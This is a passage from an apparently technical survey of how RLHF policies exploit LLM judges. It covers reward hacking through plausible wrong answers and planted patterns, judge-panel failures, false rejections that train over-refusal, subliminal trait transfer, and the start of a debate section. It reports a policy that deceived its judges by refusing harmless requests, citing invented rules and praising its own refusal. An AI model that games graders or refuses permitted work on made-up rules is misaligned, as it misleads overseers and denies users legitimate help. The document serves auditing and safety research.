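Sycophancy faces neither obstacle, because it is common before training. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, PPO multiplied the odds of sycophancy by four, whereas the planted string in the other experiment became only 8% to 13% more likely. This contrast is what we would expect from the gradient, but the experiments differ in many other ways, so they do not isolate the effect of starting frequency.

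A weak effect in one run is poor evidence that a bias is harmless, because training for longer, lowering β or starting from a policy that already shows the trait could each make training amplify the bias instead of weakening it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a framework for auditing preference labels, adds model capacity and the optimization procedure to the factors that affect how much a policy changes.

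### What to measure besides the size of the bias

**The KL budget.** An auditor needs both β and the KL divergence that the run actually reached, measured over whole answers. If a trait goes from a share of p₀ to a share of p, the run must have used at least

p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

nats. This sets a ceiling on how common any trait can have become, whatever the reward model prefers.

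| Starting share | Ceiling at 0.1 nats | Ceiling at 1 nat | Ceiling at 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 43% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 22% | 80% |
| 0.001% | 2% | 12% | 49% |

A run that stayed near 0.1 nats cannot have made a rare trait dominant overall, but at 5 nats the ceiling rules out very little. The ceiling applies only to the average over all prompts, so a trait could still dominate on one narrow topic.

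To estimate how common a trait is before training, the auditor should sample the saved starting policy separately for each kind of prompt where the trait might matter. If 3,000 answers contain no example, the auditor can be 95% confident that the trait appears in fewer than one in a thousand. That makes fast growth less likely, but the trait could still grow over a long run. For judges that only accept or reject, the auditor can also use this frequency to calculate exposure, a simpler forecast.

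The auditor can score the starting policy's answers with the reward model and average e^(r/β) separately for answers with the trait (m₁) and without it (m₀). The ratio m₁/m₀ is the factor by which the trait's odds would grow at the KL optimum. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, similar estimates of the reward gain usually settled with fewer than a thousand answers per prompt, though they needed more when β was small. Repeating the calculation with gold scores on the same scale shows how far the trait would spread if the reward were accurate. If the ratio is 20 with the reward model and 15 with gold scores, most of the predicted growth comes from the trait's correlation with quality, and removing the reward model's bonus for the trait would do little to stop it from spreading.

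## Wrong answers that an LLM judge accepts

Suppose the shop's LLM judge has no copy of the returns rules. It has to grade an answer about the lamp from the question and the answer alone, so "thirty days" looks as plausible as "sixty days". A judge that has no answer key is called *reference-free*. Developers tend to use reference-free judges where no key exists, so it is also hard for anyone else to notice when the judge accepts a wrong answer.

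### Grading how right an answer looks

A reference-free judge can work out its own answer and compare, or it can estimate how much a text resembles a correct answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge shown a finished answer estimates resemblance, so its grade measures plausibility. When the judge can't answer the question itself, it can do little else, and *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that judges struggle with such questions. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges often gave the better of two answers more than 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly less, because most answers look strong in isolation.

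*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives a typical example. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly calculated 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored the solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

Zhou measured the effect of training a policy on such grades. A four-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each problem in a set of school mathematics problems and judged them itself. Zhou then trained it with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou calls this self-play because one model supplies both the answers and the grades. The model had to answer without reasoning at length first, which kept its accuracy low. To check whether each answer was correct, Zhou compared its final number with the known solution, which the judge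 never saw.

On 1,319 held-out problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In one run, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter than before and tidily structured, but contained arithmetic errors. When Zhou replaced the judge's grades with a reward for correct final numbers and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed the same, so the judge's grades caused the inflation.

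If a is the policy's accuracy, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy equals

(1 − a) × false-positive rate − a × false-negative rate

and can't exceed 1 − a. At an accuracy of 0.20 the ceiling is 0.80, and Zhou measured 0.74. When the same model reasoned step by step on a related set of problems, it started at an accuracy of 0.84 and the gap reached only 0.09. The pipelines most at risk are those in which the policy is often wrong. False rejections narrow the gap, though they do damage of their own.

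A judge's false-positive rate also depends on which model writes the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that a reference-free judge rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A rate measured before training can therefore be inaccurate by the end of training.

### Panels that share their false acceptances

Zhou gave the trained policy's answers to judges from two other model families. A Llama judge accepted 57% of the wrong answers and a Gemma judge accepted 92%. Both rates had risen during training, although neither judge was used in it. If the original judge and these two made independent errors, all three would accept about 47% of the wrong answers. A panel that required all three to agree accepted 55%, almost as many as the Llama judge alone. Over three training runs, the panel accepted an average of 65%.

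Training against the strict panel raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. Zhou argues that this happened because all the judges respond to plausibility. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, the panel is too, under any voting rule where an extra vote for an answer never counts against it.

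Larger panels of judges share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39. Nine such judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, by the variance formula given earlier for ensembles. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provide as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore sends a panel's riskiest acceptances to a further check against evidence.

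### Making the judge answer first

When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before grading, and counted an acceptance only if that answer matched the policy's. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer the whole time.

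A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems by itself, which sets a ceiling of 7%, but its false-positive rate was 72%. It was instructed to solve each problem and compare the results, and it could not have reached that rate by doing so unless the policy's answer influenced it. An auditor can compare the false-positive rate and error rate of any judge whose questions have definite answers.

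Zhou also trained a policy on grades from a judge that solved each math problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented grade inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The remedy works only if the judge can solve the task. In a test on programming problems, each judge chose among 16 candidate programs, and Zhou compared the judge's pass rate with the results of hidden tests. Committing first cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with eight billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. Similarly, the shop's judge would only commit to a guess if it lacked the returns rules. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match exactly, so the shop could use it for a number of days but not for three sentences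 of advice. Zhou treats debate, in which a second model can point out an error, as a separate remedy.

### Forecasting which loophole training finds

Giving a judge an answer key helps, but *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often depart from a key that contradicts what they learned in training. Some judges with a key also accept text that contains no answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether an auditor can predict which of these loopholes a policy will exploit.

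In one study, seven LLM judges, each with an answer key, graded 14 patterns that involve no real mathematical work, such as stray symbols, random characters, bare claims of correctness and text addressed to the grader. Each judge graded every pattern as the answer to 471 problems. One judge accepted one of the patterns on 90% of the problems, while another accepted no pattern on more than 0.4%.

Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore defined a pattern's *exposure* as its propensity multiplied by its false-positive rate. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the number of rewards the pattern should earn per step at the start of training.

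The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote these patterns unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. At that rate, even a judge that accepted all of them would give fewer than 0.03 rewards per step for them, so the researchers raised the propensities by fine-tuning. They trained three versions of the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of the answers with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This changed a pattern's propensity without changing its false-positive rate with a given judge.

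The 36 main runs consisted of:

- 24 runs with four of the judges, each on hard and on easy prompts with all three versions of the policy;
- nine runs with the other three judges, on hard prompts only;
- three control runs with a policy whose training data contained no patterns.

Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, with 256 answers per step in groups of eight. The judge's verdict was the only reward, with no KL penalty. Every ten steps, the researchers sampled 200 answers to separate problems. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong, accepted answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

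The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six of the runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had neither. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step.

For example, an auditor might find two patterns in a pipeline that samples 256 answers per step:

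| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | 90% | 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 2.3 |
| Y | 3% | 40% | 256 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 3.1 |

A test of the judge alone would flag X, but based on exposure, the policy should exploit Y first. Lyu and colleagues also fitted a formula for timing, log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x, where x is the expected rewards per step and t is the step at which exploitation begins. It predicts step 89 for Y and step 119 for X, each to within nearly a factor of two. The time is roughly proportional to 1/x because the exploited patterns all needed a broadly similar number of rewards, between 234 and 804, before exploitation began.

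The researchers recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six, they seeded only two patterns, which together took up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. The forecast was right every time, including the predicted range of steps. In the other four, they made the training code reject one pattern, as a developer might after finding a loophole. The forecast was right in three of these, while a forecast from the false-positive rate alone was right in none. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the policy exploited a different pattern.

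Exposure predicts only the first pattern that the policy exploits. In six runs, the policy later began exploiting a second pattern, which always had a higher false-positive rate than the first. Once most groups consist mainly of answers with the first pattern, the average score in a group approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that pattern. Another pattern then becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still writes it occasionally.

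The forecast rests on one small policy, integer-answer mathematics and 14 patterns that the researchers already knew, most of which they had to plant. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from three versions of the policy. A larger policy might discover loopholes outside the list, and an auditor can't calculate the exposure of a pattern nobody has thought of. For known patterns, estimating propensity takes little compute. A pattern absent from 4,000 samples is unlikely to earn more than about 0.19 rewards per step.

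Plausible wrong answers do not have to be planted, because their propensity is the policy's error rate. Zhou's warning score for a pipeline is that error rate multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate, which makes it the exposure of wrong answers as a whole. For the four-billion-parameter model, the score before training was about 0.79 × 0.65, or 0.51. Higher scores went with larger gaps across the tasks and models Zhou tested.

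### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues classed prompts as hard if the original policy solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them five to seven times. All the exploitation occurred on hard prompts, although some patterns on easy prompts had up to 9.4 expected rewards per step.

GRPO's normalization explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

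√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

An accepted answer gets +2.47 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, and +0.54 if the judge accepts six. In the early steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard prompts and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit was worth about 2.6 times as much on a hard prompt as on an easy one. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would still have been worth about twice as much.

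Rejections count against a pattern, so on average it gains only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore tried a second score,

propensity × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is now the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy's answers. If q is 0.65, as on easy prompts, pattern Y from the table has a negative score and training should suppress it. If q is 0.20, as on hard prompts, Y scores 0.015 and X scores 0.0175, which narrowly reverses the earlier forecast.

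Both scores correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all 18 main and two-pattern runs with exploitation, so these runs don't show which score to trust when they conflict. The one failed forecast suggests that the choice can matter. In that run, the pattern with the highest exposure never spread, and its false-positive rate was 30%, barely above the judge's overall acceptance rate of 26%. For a close pair like X and Y, an auditor should expect that either could be exploited first.

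The hard and easy prompts also came from somewhat different sources. The difference in acceptance rates remained when the researchers looked at one source alone, but they did not train on prompts from a single source.

### When the more accurate judge is easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a judge with 1.5 billion parameters to check mathematical answers against a key. On a fixed set of labelled answers, fine-tuning raised the share of the judge's acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 training steps, a policy trained with the fine-tuned judge was getting rewards for stray characters and gibberish, which did not happen with the original judge.

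The original judge also accepted many such patterns in direct tests, and Huang and colleagues suspected that their policies were too weak to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared the same two judges using identical starting policies. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepted two of the seeded patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard prompts and the original in one, as their exposures predicted.

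These patterns, like the rare bad answers in Dandapanthula and colleagues' example, hardly affect an accuracy test until training makes them common. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers and its ability to reject empty ones therefore need separate tests.

Judges that output only a verdict, without written reasoning, did well on both. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with one, and the judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout. They suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to steer the verdict. A smaller judge of the same type was the one that accepted almost none of Lyu and colleagues' patterns, and no policy exploited it.

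### Whether stronger judges help

The judges in Wang's experiments also gave one-word verdicts, but they had no answer key, and policies learned to write fluent wrong solutions that the judges accepted. Wang wanted to know whether the judge's own skill or its lead over the policy determines how quickly and how much policies learn to do this. Wang trained two small policies with GRPO on school mathematics, using eight judges in 12 policy–judge pairs, and measured each judge's skill by how reliably it scored correct answers above wrong ones before training.

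Judges that were more skilled at the start tended to accept fewer wrong answers by the end. The rank correlation between initial skill and depth of deception was −0.69, and within each model family the larger judge did better. Late in training with the smaller policy, a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99% of wrong answers, while one with 7 billion accepted 47%, up from 16% at the start. Size was a poor guide across families, since two other judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted 76% and 89%.

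The evidence on speed is weaker. If the judge's lead over the policy determined the pace, a policy whose judge had a larger lead should take at least as long to reach a given level of deception. Wang compared a small policy under a three-billion-parameter judge with a larger policy under a seven-billion-parameter judge. The first pair had the larger lead, but its policy reached the chosen level of deception 3.5 times sooner. A second comparison went in the same direction. However, 12 pairs were too few to distinguish the two explanations statistically, and only one pair had a judge smaller than its policy.

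None of the pairs gained more than 0.04 in accuracy on held-out problems. When rewarded for correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 0.054, so the judges' grades had limited its improvement. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with that reward, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges.

A judge that applies a rubric still needs to be strong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b applying the rubric. They measured how often three frontier models all disagreed when the training judge newly marked a criterion as satisfied. On medical questions, this rate rose from 39% to 65% under the weaker judge and stayed between 15% and 21% under the stronger one. On an independent health benchmark, the policy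 trained with the weaker judge lost a quarter of its gain after its peak, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, and accepted a related topic in place of the required claim. An auditor who can run only a few gold checks could start with criteria that have several parts.

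In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested judges that reason at length before grading. They used gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained policies with the smaller judges. Judges that gave a score without reasoning led to reward hacking at every size up to 14 billion parameters, though it began later with larger judges. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving under the gold judge as well as the smaller judges, and their gold-judge scores rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

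The researchers read outputs from one of these policies and found that it had learned to deceive both judges by refusing harmless requests, citing invented rules that forbade them, and praising its own refusal. Changing the gold judge's instructions to target this behaviour did not stop it. The policy, built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model, scored 85.2%.

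The policies deceived the gold judge only when the smaller judges they trained with had been trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. Otherwise, they deceived the smaller judges but scored poorly with the gold judge. One possible reason is that a judge trained to reproduce another's reasoning also reproduces its weaknesses. Longer reasoning by the smaller judges also raised the gold judge's scores, but those scores can't show whether the longer reasoning made the policies better or only more deceptive.

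The gold judge was meant to be an independent check, but its scores rose along with the training judge's and did not reveal the deception. Another LLM judge is therefore a poor gold check, even if it is larger and from a different family. The deception was obvious to anyone who read the answers, and it appeared consistently in the roughly 100 that the researchers inspected. Reading a sample would not work as well for Wang's policies, whose solutions can be correct in every line except the last.

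## Losses and habits from an LLM judge that average scores hide

False rejections can make a policy stop answering a whole category of questions. If the shop's judge rejects most correct answers about clearance items, the policy may learn to reply "I don't know" to every question about them, even though it could answer.

Yue and Vance studied such losses in 814 training runs, which they describe in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They used GRPO to train two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 others for testing. The graders were:

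- an answer key;
- five reference-free judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters;
- a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also without the key;
- one of the five smaller judges with the correct answer in its prompt;
- the policy's own majority vote;
- artificial graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand.

The smaller judges gave each answer a probability of being correct. With a threshold of 0.5, a judge built on Qwen3.5 accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies trained with it learned to answer almost every question. The researchers therefore raised the thresholds, and at the strictest setting each judge accepted only about 35% of answers. On the question set with the capitals described below, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a judge this strict had to reject more than half of them. The right answers that the judges rejected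 differed from those a random grader would reject.

### Twelve answers about former capitals

Seventeen of the training questions asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered twelve correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. For example, the judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, which was below its acceptance threshold of about 98%.

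To see what the policy had learned, the researchers wrote new questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 former states and 1% of the present-day ones. In all six runs, it gave no capital for the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia or South Vietnam, but still answered for Kazakhstan.

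GRPO's normalization helps explain how so few rejections can train a model to refuse. Suppose seven of eight answers name the right capital and one says "I don't know". If the judge rejects the capital, the rewards are seven zeros and one 0.5, and "I don't know" gets an advantage of +2.47. Full credit would give it the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the judge accepts the capital, "I don't know" gets −2.47.

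To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the live judge with fixed copies of judges' rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve known capitals. The strict copy accepted about 35% of answers, and the lenient copy accepted about as many as the answer key did.

| Known former capitals rejected in training | Llama, strict grader | Qwen, strict grader | Llama, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
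| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% | not run |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% | not run |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

Each percentage is the share of known former capitals that the policy refused to give on new questions, averaged over two or three runs. Under the strict grader, rejecting four answers among 750 training questions was enough to make Llama refuse to give most known former capitals.

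Live judges were less consistent at the lenient setting. Llama lost an average of 42% and 38% of the former capitals under two of them, with individual runs ranging from 10% to 68%, but only 3% and 7% under two others.

The policies also treated former and present-day states more differently than their judges did. A strict judge built on OLMo rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. A judge's rejection rates can therefore indicate a loss without predicting its size.

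### Why ordinary monitoring missed the loss

For comparison, the researchers trained policies with an answer key that also rejected correct answers at random, and matched them to judge-trained policies that said "I don't know" equally often. The policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and those trained with random rejections refused 26.6. The total loss was similar, but the strict judges concentrated it in certain kinds of question. Llama lost about half of its answers about former capitals with random rejection, compared with 89–98% with the strict judges.

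The lenient experiment with fixed verdicts was even harder to monitor. Whether the grader accepted or rejected the twelve capitals, Llama said "I don't know" to only 6–8% of ordinary test questions. The reward recalculated with the answer key fell from 74.1 to 71.4 out of 100, a drop a developer could easily attribute to variation between runs.

Reading samples would not help much either, because an "I don't know" looks like honest uncertainty even when the policy could have answered. The reader has to find out whether it could.

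The researchers blocked the first token of "I don't know" and its variants while the trained policy wrote. Llama then gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about under the Qwen judge. Training had changed when the policy answered but left most of its knowledge intact. But four Qwen runs on another question set ended up saying "I don't know" to almost everything, and with refusal blocked they answered only 4% of new questions correctly, compared with 26% before training.

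### Which verdicts spread to new questions

On a new question, the policy can apply only what it can recognize in the question or in its own answer. Yue and Vance measured how much of each grader's effect carried over from training questions to new ones.

| What the grader's errors depended on | Share of the effect on new questions |
|---|---|
| An arbitrary list of question–answer pairs | 1% |
| Wrong answers that one judge accepts more than others do | 9% |
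| A strict judge's own rejections | 17–27% |
| The length of the answer | 67% |
| The type of question | 77–87% |

A policy can memorize a wrong answer that the judge accepts, but it mostly repeats that answer only for the same question. Training on correct verdicts also carries over little to new questions. On those questions, policies trained by graders with access to the correct answers corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than policies trained on their own majority vote. They were about as good at choosing which questions to answer as the untrained model could be by sampling 32 answers and abstaining when the samples disagreed.

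A judge's preferences about form spread easily to new questions. In all eight runs where the grader accepted long wrong answers, the models also gave longer answers to new questions. Such changes can help. Under the OLMo judge, Llama began answering one set of questions in full sentences and got about a third of its previously wrong answers right. But a smaller model trained without a KL penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

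A habit can also spread without visibly affecting accuracy. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to make models trained on a provider's scores traceable, so they instructed judges to raise or lower scores by 5% of the scale according to features such as quotation style. The trained models received only the scores, yet the preferred form became 6 to 65 percentage points more common when the judge favoured a single feature. Accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +2.1 points.

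False rejections do less lasting harm when the policy can avoid the rejected trait and still do the task. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a grader that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting marker. The models dropped the marker and eventually did about as well as models trained with a perfect grader. A policy asked for a former capital has no such workaround because it cannot change the question, so "I don't know" is the only response left that earns a reward.

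An answer key can cause losses too. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% were right. The checker had often rejected them over differences in language, formatting or notation. On one of Yue and Vance's question sets, the key rejected 37–39% of right answers across all kinds of question. The policies began refusing questions in general, and Llama eventually answered "I don't know" to 70% of new questions.

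### Why a five-judge jury kept the fault

The researchers also trained policies with a jury that accepted an answer if at least three of the five judges did. The jury, set to the same strictness, rejected eleven of the twelve known former capitals for Qwen and ten for Llama, and the policies refused 85% and 95% of such capitals, respectively. The jury failed because its members often rejected the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others did too 76–88% of the time.

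The jury distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any single member, which could allow a looser threshold. If the threshold had been loosened until the jury accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did at a middle setting, the jury would have rejected only two of the twelve capitals in one case and four in the other. The researchers did not train a policy with this looser threshold.

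Choosing better judges from different companies may not make their errors more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right on 91–93% of comparisons in one benchmark. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Adding weaker open-weight judges to a panel of frontier models roughly doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges. More elaborate voting helps less; in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, standard ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the right answers.

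Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts contradictions that models share, but notes that internally consistent errors produce no contradictions. Judges that consistently reject former capitals would therefore pass such a check.

### Grading by the policy's own majority vote

The majority-vote grader takes its answer key from the untrained model, without using labels or a judge. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 of that model's answers to each question. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

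Across six combinations of model and question set, policies trained this way scored an average of 0.2 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those trained with the answer key. Llama refused 11% of the known former capitals and Qwen refused 9%. The untrained models gave these answers consistently, so the vote mostly preserved the category, rejecting none of Llama's twelve known capitals and one of Qwen's.

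A majority vote can't correct an error that the model makes consistently. On one question set, Qwen's answers with 20 to 25 matching samples were right 47% of the time, and the trained policy scored 3.4 points below the policy trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples fixed this. But when all 32 had to match, Llama lost 59% of the former capitals, so a developer still needs a labelled sample to choose the cutoff. Claude Sonnet and the judge with the correct answer in its prompt (at its default threshold) scored two to three points higher than the vote, and their policies kept the capitals.

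### Counting false rejections by kind

An auditor can look for such losses before and after training:

1. Sample the starting policy's answers and keep those that a gold check marks as right. If labels are scarce, use answers that the policy gives in at least 31 of 32 samples, about 90% of which were right in these experiments.
2. Score them with the judge at the exact threshold that training will use.
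3. Sort the answers by kind of question and count the rejections in each kind. Split broad kinds where possible.
4. After training, ask new questions of each kind that the starting policy answered correctly, and count the refusals.
5. Compare these counts with a policy trained on equally strict random rejections, to separate the judge's effect from the effect of strictness.
6. Block refusals and see which answers return.

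In step 3, the strict judges rejected 62% of Llama's confident, correct answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". The researchers then asked 2,569 new questions of various kinds. After training with the strict judges, Llama refused 83% of the country questions it had answered reliably before training, compared with 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

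Broad categories can hide a loss. The judges rejected only 18% of Llama's confident, correct answers about capitals, because most of those questions concerned familiar countries. On the new questions, which included more obscure places and former states, Llama refused to name 87% of the capitals it knew. Rejection counts also predicted refusals less well when the judges were lenient. Across ten kinds of question, the rank correlation between the two was 0.65 at the strictest setting and 0.14 when the judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Step 4 is therefore necessary even if step 3 finds nothing.

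### Traits passed on through neutral text

Sorting answers by kind works only if the affected ones have something recognizable in common. Some researchers have tested whether a judge can pass on a trait by scoring text unrelated to that trait.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy of the model, with instructions that it loved a certain animal, acted as the judge. They measured how much these instructions raised the probability the judge assigned to each list. They labelled the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the neutral model on these pairs with DPO. They trained another model on the same pairs with the labels reversed.

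Both models then answered 50 multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal. The first model gave the target animal a higher probability than the reversed model did on 96% of questions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas, which is close to chance. The effect did not persist when the judge picked its preferred list in words, as most LLM judges do. When the bias was only in the judge's instructions, the figures were 12%, 0% and 34%, so the models tended to move in the wrong direction. A judge fine-tuned to have the preference gave mixed results.

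In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used ordinary GRPO to train small models that wrote invented words or numbers. The reward was the probability that a judge biased toward one animal assigned to the text. They compared each policy with one whose judge preferred a different animal, and detected transfer of the judge's preference in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, judge type, text type and animal pair. In those 17, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed between the policies by roughly 2% to 18%. The signal lay in superficial patterns, such as letters shared with the animal's name or the size of the numbers. Rewarding both policies with the average of the two judges' scores removed the effect in the two combinations where they tried it.

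Kim and Choi did not detect transfer in any individual combination when the judge came from a different model family or had eight billion parameters. When judges were instructed to like rude or harsh answers, the policies' implied choices between self-descriptions shifted by at most about one percentage point. These effects are far smaller than the loss of the former capitals and depend on a close match between judge and policy.

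The choice of training pairs may be a less restricted route for passing on hidden traits. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* studies the hidden effects of selecting subsets of ordinary preference data, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) builds on it. The selection method keeps the pairs for which a biasing prompt makes a teacher model favour the preferred answer more strongly. DPO on these pairs strengthened the trait more than DPO on a random subset, even in models unrelated to the teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* also recovered prompts describing the trait from the selected data, which suggests that an auditor should ask for the training pairs as well as the judge.

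### Short answers and open-ended writing

Both categories that Yue and Vance found came from short factual questions, where a program can recognize a refusal and usually a correct answer. They also considered an open-ended task and had two judges score untrained models' replies to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests. The judges' rejections of harmless replies did not concentrate in any of the ten categories, so they could not use the task to test the mechanism and trained no models on it. It is not known whether such losses spread in longer writing.

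In an open-ended answer, the policy can also avoid rejection in ways other than saying "I don't know". It could hedge, give a vaguer answer or leave out the disputed point, and a count of refusals would miss all of these. Blocking a refusal phrase would not restore a paragraph that the policy has learned to omit. The majority vote would be hard to apply because two good answers rarely match word for word.

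## Debate before a judge that can be misled

In a debate, a second model tries to point out faults that a judge grading a single answer would have to find unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then picks a winner, and whatever one model gains, the other loses. After training, the developer can drop the debate and use only the opening answers.

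Suppose one model tells a customer that a lamp can be returned after forty days, and its opponent quotes the shop's rule setting the limit at thirty. The judge only has to check that rule and doesn't need to know the rest. Debate relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honest answers win more often and training reinforces them.

A debate can also settle questions too large for the judge to work through alone. Suppose Alice, the first debater, states how many prime numbers there are below one million and how many of them are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, names that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to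 fast computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long that takes. A judge that only checks finished answers is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

A debate transcript is readable, but it doesn't show why the judge reached its verdict. The verdict may have depended on a quoted rule, a confident tone or who spoke last, and training reinforces whichever factor decided it.

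### Training with an opponent

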